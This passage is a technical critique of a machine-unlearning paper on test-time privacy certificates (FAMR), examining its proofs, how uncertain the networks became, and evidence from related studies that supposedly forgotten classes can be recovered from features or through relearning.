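Their definition compares the released model with the optimum itself, but their proof adds the same noise to both. If the objective has a single optimum, the released model fails the definition as written, because an inspector could tell it from the optimum by checking whether the weights match exactly. The proof supports only the claim that the released model is close to a noisy copy of the optimum, which can be true even when the noise is large enough to make both models useless.

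Ashiq and colleagues also state that their test-time privacy certificate and certified unlearning cannot both hold for overlapping forget sets. For example, suppose that retrained models give a certain protected image a top probability above 0.5 in 99% of cases, while models near the uniform-prediction optimum do so in 1%. Let q be the chance that the released model gives the image a top probability above 0.5. With δ = 0, certified unlearning requires 0.99 ≤ e^ε q, and the test-time privacy certificate requires q ≤ 0.01 e^ε. Together, these require e^(2ε) ≥ 99, so at least one of the two certificates needs ε ≥ 2.3, but the paper's definition only allows values below 1.

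The conflict would disappear for images on which a retrained model's predictions are already close to uniform, but most retrained models are confident about most images. A company could still unlearn one set of images and protect a different set. It would then have to compare its model with one retrained without the first set and made uncertain about the second.

### How uncertain did the networks become?

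In their main experiments, Ashiq and colleagues protected 100 training images with the simpler method and θ = 0.75. They measured *confidence distance*, the amount by which the top probability exceeds 1/C, averaged over the protected images. They sorted SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, into 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Retained accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Confidence distance |
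|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, SVHN | 99.6 to 99.5 | 94.8 to 94.4 | 0.980 to 0.280 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 to 94.7 | 95.2 to 90.0 | 0.900 to 0.270 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 100.0 to 91.4 | 78.3 to 65.5 | 0.902 to 0.298 |
| Small ViT, CIFAR-100 | 95.2 to 91.6 | 90.1 to 85.1 | 0.942 to 0.036 |
| Base ViT, Tiny-ImageNet | 95.0 to 91.8 | 91.7 to 88.3 | 0.822 to 0.037 |

On SVHN, confidence distance fell by a factor of 3.5 with little loss of accuracy. The losses are 0.01% and 0.04% in the paper's text, but 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points in its table. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-100, where ResNet50 lost almost 13 points on the test set. The vision transformers' predictions came much closer to uniform than the ResNets' did, which is encouraging for FAMR's choice of architecture. Retraining without the protected images hardly reduced confidence distance, which was still 0.964 on SVHN.

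The uncertainty was fairly specific to the protected images. On SVHN, the confidence distance was still 0.855 for test images. Label differential privacy, a training method that hides the labels of all the data, gave similar distances for the protected images (0.282) and the test images (0.285).

However, an average can hide a few confident predictions. On SVHN, the average would also be 0.28 if 28 of 100 protected images had a top probability of 1 and the other 72 had exactly uniform predictions. A direct check of the largest value would rule this out.

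The top class also still carried information about the correct label. After the procedure, the ResNet50 networks ranked the correct class first for 40% of the protected images on SVHN, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, so someone who took the top class and ignored its confidence would be right about half the time.

Confidence distance has another weakness when several classes have the same consequence. A ten-class prediction of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 has a confidence distance of only 0.2. Ashiq and colleagues consider such a prediction acceptable, because the adversary has little confidence in any one class. But if the first three classes were all skin cancers, the insurer could infer a 90% chance of cancer.

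Results for ResNet50 depended heavily on when training stopped. On CIFAR-10, confidence distance fell from 0.899 to 0.131 over the first 30 epochs, then rose to 0.665 by epoch 100. Over those last 70 epochs, test accuracy recovered from 85.3% to 94.0%. Ashiq and colleagues therefore stop training early, once a network is uncertain enough about the protected images and accurate enough on the rest.

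Early stopping is hard to reconcile with the certificate. If longer training brings a network closer to the objective's optimum, as is normally expected, then ResNet50 may make quite confident predictions on the protected images at that optimum. A certificate of closeness to the optimum would then not guarantee uniform predictions. ResNet8, a much smaller network, did not have this problem and ended at 0.245.

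### Is the optimum itself close to uniform?

Proposition 4.1 by Ashiq and colleagues addresses this question. It compares the optimum with a network whose weights are all zero, which gives a uniform prediction for every image:

1. The all-zero network has a forgetting loss of zero, a retain loss of |D_r| ln C and no penalty. Here |D_r| is the number of retained images.
2. The optimum cannot have a higher total, so θ L_uniform ≤ (1 − θ)|D_r| ln C.
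3. Dividing by θ and applying a form of Pinsker's inequality gives

largest deviation from uniform ≤ √(2 ((1 − θ)/θ) |D_r| ln C)

The argument is correct, but the bound is too large to be useful. With 50,000 retained images, ten classes and θ = 0.75, it is about 277, whereas no probability can deviate from 0.1 by more than 0.9. The sharper form of the inequality used above would only halve the bound, to about 139.

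To guarantee a deviation of at most 0.1, 1 − θ would have to be about 0.00000004. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 became too inaccurate well before θ got that close to 1. Its accuracy on retained images was 56.8% at θ = 0.85 and 10.7% at θ = 0.95, which is barely above guessing.

The bound is large because it compares the optimum with the all-zero network, which also gives uniform predictions on every retained image. Comparing the optimum with better weights would tighten the bound. Suppose some weights give exactly uniform predictions on 100 protected images and a retain loss of 0.0001 per image, or 5 in total. Ignoring the weight penalty, the forgetting loss at the optimum for θ = 0.75 is then at most 5/3, or 0.017 per protected image, so the average deviation is at most 0.09. But anyone who had found such weights could release them and check their predictions directly, without the theorem.

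Ashiq and colleagues also bound the rise in the retain loss, and they describe this bound as tight and non-vacuous. For logistic regression on MNIST, the bound is 3.37 as θ approaches 1, while the measured rise is 1.68. If these are averages per image, as their size suggests, comparison with the all-zero network gives a better limit. For any θ below 1, the average retain loss at the optimum cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30. Their bound is more informative at small θ, where it approaches zero.

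### How much noise does the theorem require?

The bound on distance, equation F.20, has the same form as the one by Zhang and colleagues for retraining:

Δ = 2R(MR + λ)/(λ + μ)

R again bounds the length of the weight vector, M bounds the rate at which second derivatives vary, and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The theorem requires λ to exceed the norm of H, so λ + μ is less than 2λ, and this alone makes Δ larger than R.

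The bound is even worse for a softmax classifier. Shifting every bias equally changes neither loss, so μ cannot be positive and Δ is at least 2R. As with the bound by Zhang and colleagues, the original network is already within 2R of the optimum before the Newton step.

Ashiq and colleagues tested the certified method only on logistic regression for MNIST. They used R = 10, M = 1, μ = 0 and λ = 0.0001, and did not report ε or δ. With these settings, the formula gives a Δ of about two million. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ would have to be about 9.7 million.

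They set σ to 0.001 by hand, following Zhang and colleagues, and acknowledge that the resulting ε and δ are large. Even the trivial distance of 20 would require a σ of 97. Adding that much noise to each of the classifier's 7,850 weights would mean adding a noise vector of length about 8,600 to a weight vector of length at most 10.

The true gap may be much smaller than either bound, because Newton steps often work well for logistic regression. But at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, noise of 0.001 can hide a gap of at most 0.0002, and the paper doesn't show that the gap is that small.

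Setting μ to zero also requires a convex objective. To get one, Ashiq and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared distance between the prediction and the uniform target. This loss is not convex in the weights, although they state that it is. It never exceeds 1, and a nonconstant convex function defined for all weights must grow without limit in some direction.

FAMR's direction, KL(u ‖ p), would have worked. It is convex in the logits, which are linear in the weights in logistic regression, so the whole objective would be strongly convex with constant λ. The length of its gradient divided by λ would then bound the distance to the optimum. With λ = 0.0001, a gradient of length 0.00001 would give a Δ of 0.1. Anyone with the data could compute this bound without guessing M or R.

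### What did the certified step add?

The certified classifier did become less confident. With 100 protected images and θ = 0.75, confidence distance fell from 0.807 to 0.280, and accuracy on retained images fell from 92.1% to 87.1%. But Ashiq and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for 50 epochs before the Newton step, and they report the results before and after the step separately:

| θ | Retained accuracy (%), before and after | Confidence distance, before and after |
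|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90.1, 91.6 | 0.283, 0.324 |
| 0.50 | 89.3, 90.5 | 0.215, 0.300 |
| 0.75 | 88.4, 87.1 | 0.154, 0.280 |
| 0.95 | 85.4, 85.0 | 0.097, 0.092 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the uniformity in the predictions. At θ = 0.75, the setting for the main results, the certified step made the classifier less accurate and more confident about the protected images. The step moves the classifier toward the optimum of the whole objective, which may be more confident about those images than the fine-tuned classifier was.

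The method also failed on larger forget sets. Accuracy on retained images was 85.4% with 250 protected images but only 5.7% with 500, which is worse than guessing. The confidence distance with 500 was 0.824. Ashiq and colleagues suggest that a larger forget set makes the Hessian larger and therefore the Newton step too long. But the step uses the inverse of the Hessian, so higher curvature should normally shorten it. Directions with very low or slightly negative curvature seem a more likely cause, and the squared loss allows both.

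This failure does not show up in the certificate. Because R, M, μ and λ are fixed, the formula gives the same Δ for 100 images as for 500, and adding the same noise would give the same guarantee in both cases. Running the classifier once on the protected images would have revealed the problem.

### Altered and similar images

Unlike a direct check, the certificate covers any test of the released model, including its predictions on images nobody has listed. But it only guarantees that those predictions resemble the noisy optimum's, and the theorems don't establish what the optimum predicts for an altered image.

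Ashiq and colleagues therefore tested altered images on networks produced by the simpler method. They made changes too small to see, either by adding random noise or by following the gradient that raises the network's confidence. The protection weakened in most cases. The strongest attack raised the confidence distance of a small MNIST network from 0.037 to 0.632, and of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 from 0.270 to 0.425. On SVHN, random noise alone raised it from 0.289 to 0.519, so simply resaving an image might bring back a fairly confident prediction.

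They respond that accuracy on the altered images was usually low, so an attacker would mostly be confident but wrong. This offers little reassurance against the threat they describe, because the melanoma label in their own example is also wrong and the insurer can still act on it.

The paper also tests similar images that nobody had asked to protect, by finding the test image closest to each protected image, pixel by pixel. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 still classified 90% of these neighbours correctly, compared with 96% before, with a confidence distance of 0.700. This is good for other people whose pictures the network classifies, but it also suggests that a second photograph of the same birthmark would get a confident prediction unless the provider protected that one too.

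A provider could extend the direct check to cover small changes to an image. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, review methods that pass a whole range of inputs through a network and calculate limits on its outputs. These methods are *sound*, meaning they never certify a false property, but many are *incomplete*, meaning they may fail to certify a true one. If such a method shows that no two logits differ by more than g anywhere in the range, then every probability is at most

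e^g / (e^g + C − 1)

For ten classes and g = 0.5, this is 0.155.

The calculation is easy for logistic regression. Changing every pixel by at most γ changes the difference between two logits by at most γ times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Suppose that sum is 100 for every pair of classes and γ is 2/255, about two steps of brightness on the usual scale. The top probability of an exactly uniform prediction could then rise to at most 0.196. This guarantee is deterministic and needs no noise. For deep networks, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the method might fail to certify a network that is safe. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new photograph, which may differ from the old one by more than γ in every pixel.

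### Certifying other properties of the outputs

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, propose a different way to control outputs, in this case for language models. Most unlearning methods add a forgetting term to the objective and accept whatever amount of forgetting results. SAUL instead minimises the loss on retained text subject to a condition that the loss on forgotten text is at least α. A multiplier λ controls how hard the method pushes toward forgetting, and each step updates it to

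max(0, λ + s(α − L_forget)), where s is a step size

In one setting, α is 10 and s is 0.001. If the forgetting loss is 4, λ rises by 0.006 per step. At a loss of 12, λ falls by 0.002 per step, and when λ reaches zero the method trains only on retained text. On a benchmark about invented authors, the full method scored 72.8 for retained knowledge, compared with 57.3 for a version without the constraint. Both versions forgot the chosen authors almost completely.

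Choi and colleagues also introduce a margin-based certificate that relates the threshold to the model's predictions. An auditor can apply it to a finished model, as with the direct check for uniformity. Choi and colleagues offer no formal guarantee against adversarial prompts, further training or other attempts at recovery.

A minimum loss is a weaker requirement than a uniform prediction. It limits the probability of the right answer but not of any wrong one, so a confident wrong answer can satisfy it. In a similar case from their examples, the model was asked to name an author from Kuwait City whom it was meant to forget, and it answered with a fluent sentence naming somebody else. Such an answer may be fine for removing a fact, but it would not provide test-time privacy.

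Their controller could suit FAMR well if the condition were reversed, so that training minimised drift while keeping the total forgetting loss at or below 0.02. If training met that limit, the prediction for every listed image would be within 0.1 of uniform by Pinsker's inequality, and nobody would have to choose λ by hand.

Sosnin and colleagues work on a certificate that connects a model's outputs to retraining. They note that existing unlearning certificates bound the distance between weights, whereas their framework aims to certify the model's behavior. At each training step, it maintains a region containing every set of weights that training could have reached if some of the data had been missing.

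For example, suppose a single weight starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradients on three examples are −4, −1 and −2. One step of descent on their sum gives a weight of 0.7. Leaving out one example gives 0.3, 0.6 or 0.5, so the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 contains all four possible weights. The next step has to bound the gradients over that whole interval, which usually makes the new interval wider. After the last step, the method bounds the network's predictions for all weights in the final region.

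If every set of weights in the region labels an image "cat", then retraining without the missing examples would not change that label. This guarantees a retrained model's prediction without retraining. The method is sound but incomplete, so when the region grows too wide, we cannot tell whether retraining would change the label.

Such a guarantee could also show where the two aims of forgetting conflict. If every set of weights in the region assigned "cat" a probability of at least 0.8 on a forgotten image, a uniform prediction on that image would provably differ from the retrained model's prediction.

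## Can the forgotten information be recovered from weights that moved little?

In a typical image classifier, the layers before the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called its *features*. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights to produce the logits. A method can flatten a prediction by changing the features, the last layer or both, and the prediction alone does not show which of these changed.

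A very small change to the last layer can be enough. Suppose a ten-class network gives all images of one class the same features, and the features of the ten classes have length 10 and point as far apart as possible. Well-trained networks often come close to this pattern, which researchers call neural collapse. Suppose also that each class's last-layer weights point in the same direction as its features, and that the correct class gets a probability of 0.99. To forget cats, one can set the last layer's weights for "cat" to zero and add a small multiple of the cat features to the weights for each other class. (This example is original.) The effects are as follows:

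- Every cat image gets a probability of exactly 0.1 for every class.
- Images of the other classes get 0.989 for the correct class, down from 0.990.
- The drift is 0.64.
- The features of every image, including the cats, stay exactly the same.

A minimiser of the anchored objective never drifts further than weights that give uniform outputs on the forget set, so its drift here is also at most 0.64. Real features vary within a class, and gradient descent would probably spread the change over several layers, but the objective does not require the features to change.

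Even matching a retrained model's outputs would not show that the forgotten information is unrecoverable. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves that two networks can give the same outputs on all the training data while their features differ.

### What remains in the features?

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested features with a linear probe. They froze every layer except the last, trained a new last layer on all the data, including the forgotten class, and measured its accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-18 networks that forgot one CIFAR-10 class:

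| Network | Forgotten class, own last layer (%) | Forgotten class, linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus a retain loss) | 0.0 | 67.1 |

Of these methods, unlearning with random labels is the closest to using a uniform target. As it ran, the network's own accuracy on the class dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy stayed close to its original level throughout.

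The retrained network's 77.4% is the baseline, because features learned from nine classes can also separate a tenth. Only a score above it suggests that something remains from the forgotten data. Random labels exceeded it by 15 points, but SCRUB and NegGrad+ did not exceed it. With one CIFAR-100 class forgotten, the retrained network's probe scored 85.2%, higher than the original's 75.0% and higher than any unlearning method's. With ten CIFAR-100 classes forgotten, random labels again scored above retraining, at 72.1% compared with 60.9%.

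Gao and colleagues also ran the unlearning methods on the last layer alone. With random labels, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was again zero, and accuracy on the retained classes was 93.4%, slightly better than the 92.9% from changing every layer. This network's features are identical to the original's, yet it passes the usual output tests.

The same problem appears at a larger scale. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) had a ResNet-50 forget 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then compared its features with the original network's on a similarity scale from 0 to 100. The DELETE method cut accuracy on the forgotten training images to 1.6%, but the network's features still scored 97.2, compared with 86.2 for a retrained network. For one photograph of a Rottweiler, the same five images had the most similar features before and after unlearning, though in a different order.

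Low similarity doesn't show that unlearning succeeded either. Random labels reduced it to 3.4 in this test, but accuracy on retained test images fell from 76.5% to 9.0%. The same kind of target left the features nearly intact on CIFAR-10 but severely damaged them on ImageNet, so one would have to measure FAMR's effect on features directly.

### Recovery without any images

A linear probe is trained on labelled images of the forgotten class, so its accuracy may partly come from learning the class afresh. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) removed this possibility by adjusting the last layer of the unlearned ResNet-18 using only the model itself, without any images. They then tested it on real images. The table shows average accuracy on the forgotten class before and after the adjustment.

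| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 to 32.7 | 0.0 to 46.7 | 0.0 to 39.4 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 to 96.2 | 0.0 to 97.1 | 3.4 to 44.2 |
| Random labels | 12.8 to 71.6 | 2.7 to 81.9 | 0.8 to 49.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 to 33.2 | 1.0 to 75.0 | 0.0 to 35.8 |

Bad Teacher is especially relevant to FAMR because it trains the network to copy nearly uniform predictions on the forget set. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it allowed almost complete recovery, far more than the retrained network did. Accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes fell by about four points in the process. On Tiny-ImageNet, recovery was only five points higher than for the retrained network.

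Recovery may be possible because the forgotten images' features stay clustered. For one CIFAR-10 class, the forgotten images stayed in a tight cluster after Bad Teacher, and accuracy recovered to 99.8%. NegGrad+ scattered the images of the same class among the others, and accuracy recovered to only 11.0%. A uniform target is the same for every forgotten image, so training toward it does not push the network to break up such a cluster.

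In these experiments, the network regains the ability to recognise a class. Dehghani and colleagues do not claim to have reconstructed any training images or shown that the network memorised them. If a deletion request concerns one person's photograph, recovering a class such as "cat" reveals little, but recovering a class that consists of that person's face could matter a great deal.

*Relearning*, the return of forgotten behaviour after brief further training, gives another way to compare unlearned networks with retrained ones. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports how long networks took to reach 90% accuracy on a forgotten class when the further training included five images of it. Seven of ten retrained networks reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. Networks unlearned with SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, took 25 to 35 epochs and kept higher accuracy on the other classes.

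Networks unlearned with the Amnesiac method did not recover in any of three runs, even though their features for the forgotten class were among the least similar to a retrained network's. The similarity was 0.09, compared with 0.80 between retrained networks. A network can therefore differ greatly from a retrained one without being easy to restore.

### Does staying close make relearning easier?

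Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that further training can restore accuracy on forgotten images even when it includes none of them. They had ResNet-18 networks forget 500 atypical CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes. Typical ones would have revealed little, because a retrained network still recognises them. After unlearning with one of twelve methods, each network trained for ten more epochs on the retain set, plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images. They then measured accuracy on the forgotten images left out of this training.

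With no forgotten images included, the retrained network stayed at just under 50%, while several unlearned networks, including those from SCRUB and random labels, rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The random-label method drew a new label at every step, so it closely matches a uniform target.

The networks that relearned most easily had moved the least from their original weights. Methods that pull the weights toward zero moved them further and resisted relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed two methods to increase the distance:

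- One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set. In a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a distance of about 67.
- The other trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from θ0, which amounts to FAMR's anchor with its sign reversed.

These two methods moved the weights furthest and resisted relearning best. The distance itself seems to contribute to the resistance, because adding the reward for distance to networks already treated with SCRUB made them substantially more resistant.

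The anchor's limit on drift guarantees that FAMR's weights stay near θ0, but in these experiments staying near θ0 was associated with easy relearning. A small drift should therefore worry an auditor who cares about recovery.

None of these studies tests FAMR. The closest evidence comes from random labels and Bad Teacher, which use similar targets but no anchor. An anchor would tend to keep the weights even closer to their original values. More reassuringly, rounding the weights to fewer bits did not restore the forgotten images in these small classifiers, although it can bring back forgotten text in language models.

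### Which weights moved?

The earlier two-weight classifier shows why distance alone cannot explain recovery. FAMR lowers w₁ and w₂ equally, but the retained image depends only on w₁. Further training on that image can raise w₁ again and undo half of the forgetting, but it cannot change w₂, whose input is zero.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, turned this idea into a measure for language models. They compare how strongly each weight's input responds to forgotten text, a_f, and to retained text, a_r. Each weight W then gets two importance scores:

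F = |W| a_f / a_r and R = |W| a_r / a_f

(A small constant prevents division by zero.) If D lists the squared changes in the weights, the measure is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

This measure is high when unlearning mainly changed the weights that matter to the forgotten text and left alone those that matter to the retained text. Computing it requires no relearning.

The tests used two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, that had to forget facts about invented authors. Applying five unlearning methods to each model, with three sizes of forget set, gave 30 unlearned models, none of which had collapsed. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the amount of relearning, so a more negative number means the measure is a better predictor of resistance to relearning.

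| Models | Distance | Which weights moved |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 1 billion parameters only | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3 billion parameters only | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Without the method that Chen and colleagues designed (24 models) | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The distance the weights moved was, by itself, a poor predictor of how much forgotten text could be recovered. In the larger model, a pruning method moved the weights by an average of 192, while a gradient-based method called NPO moved them by only 1.5. Yet the pruned models recovered about twice as much forgotten text as the NPO models.

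These results weaken the case against the anchor, since a small change to the right weights could be hard to reverse. But FAMR cannot identify those weights, because it does not measure how they respond to retained data. The measure also does little to distinguish among methods that, like FAMR, change nearly all the weights, since they all scored close to zero. It mainly separated them from pruning methods, which change only selected weights.

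### Giving up closeness for robustness

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the starting weights. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone to represent perfect forgetting of Korean. They then trained two students to copy the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained all the models on Korean text, the student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

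Lee and colleagues also tested a uniform target, combined with ordinary training on retained text and no anchor. This model relearned Korean quickly too. A second model, trained from random weights to match the first model's outputs, relearned Korean much more slowly.

Training a new model this way is expensive, so they propose a compromise called UNDO:

1. Unlearn with a standard method, such as the uniform target.
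2. Damage the resulting weights by replacing θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is a random set of weights. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the weights are completely random.
3. Train the damaged model to copy the outputs of the undamaged one, a process known as distillation.

A larger α made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing the damage took more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

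FAMR takes far less computation than UNDO. Its run on one CIFAR-100 class processes about 0.2% as many images as the original network's fine-tuning did. If UNDO needed the same share of that fine-tuning's computation as it did of training computation in the language experiments, it would take 300 to 400 times as much computation as FAMR. UNDO also needs a broad supply of training data for the repair, although that data does not need labels.

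UNDO worked less well on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. It improved resistance to relearning but lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

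Another option is to anchor a model's outputs instead of its weights. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) keep a language model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's while training its features for toxic and harmless text to be indistinguishable. They report better resistance to relearning than earlier methods that act on outputs or features. An output anchor protects retained behaviour directly and leaves the weights free to move, but it requires retained text.

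### When the anchor still makes sense

Nearly all the robust methods damage the network and then repair it with retained data. Someone who has only the trained weights and the forget set cannot make that repair, and adding noise of length 67 without repairing the network could ruin it. Even with retained data, the methods that best resisted relearning in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments had the lowest test accuracy. Without retained data, staying close to θ0 may be the only practical way to keep the network useful.

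Recovery may also be irrelevant if outsiders never get the weights. Users who only receive predictions through a company's website cannot retrain the last layer, and *Erased, but Not Gone* accepts that output measures remain useful in such settings. Flat predictions may be enough to stop an insurer from getting a confident diagnosis from the website, provided they stay flat when someone slightly alters the image. The anchor is much harder to defend for a model whose weights are public.

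Relearning can also happen without an attacker. In experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, models relearned forgotten images after ten epochs of ordinary training on retained ones, and a company might do similar training in a routine update. Training on new images from the same source had a somewhat weaker effect. A company that relies on flat predictions would need to check them again after every update.
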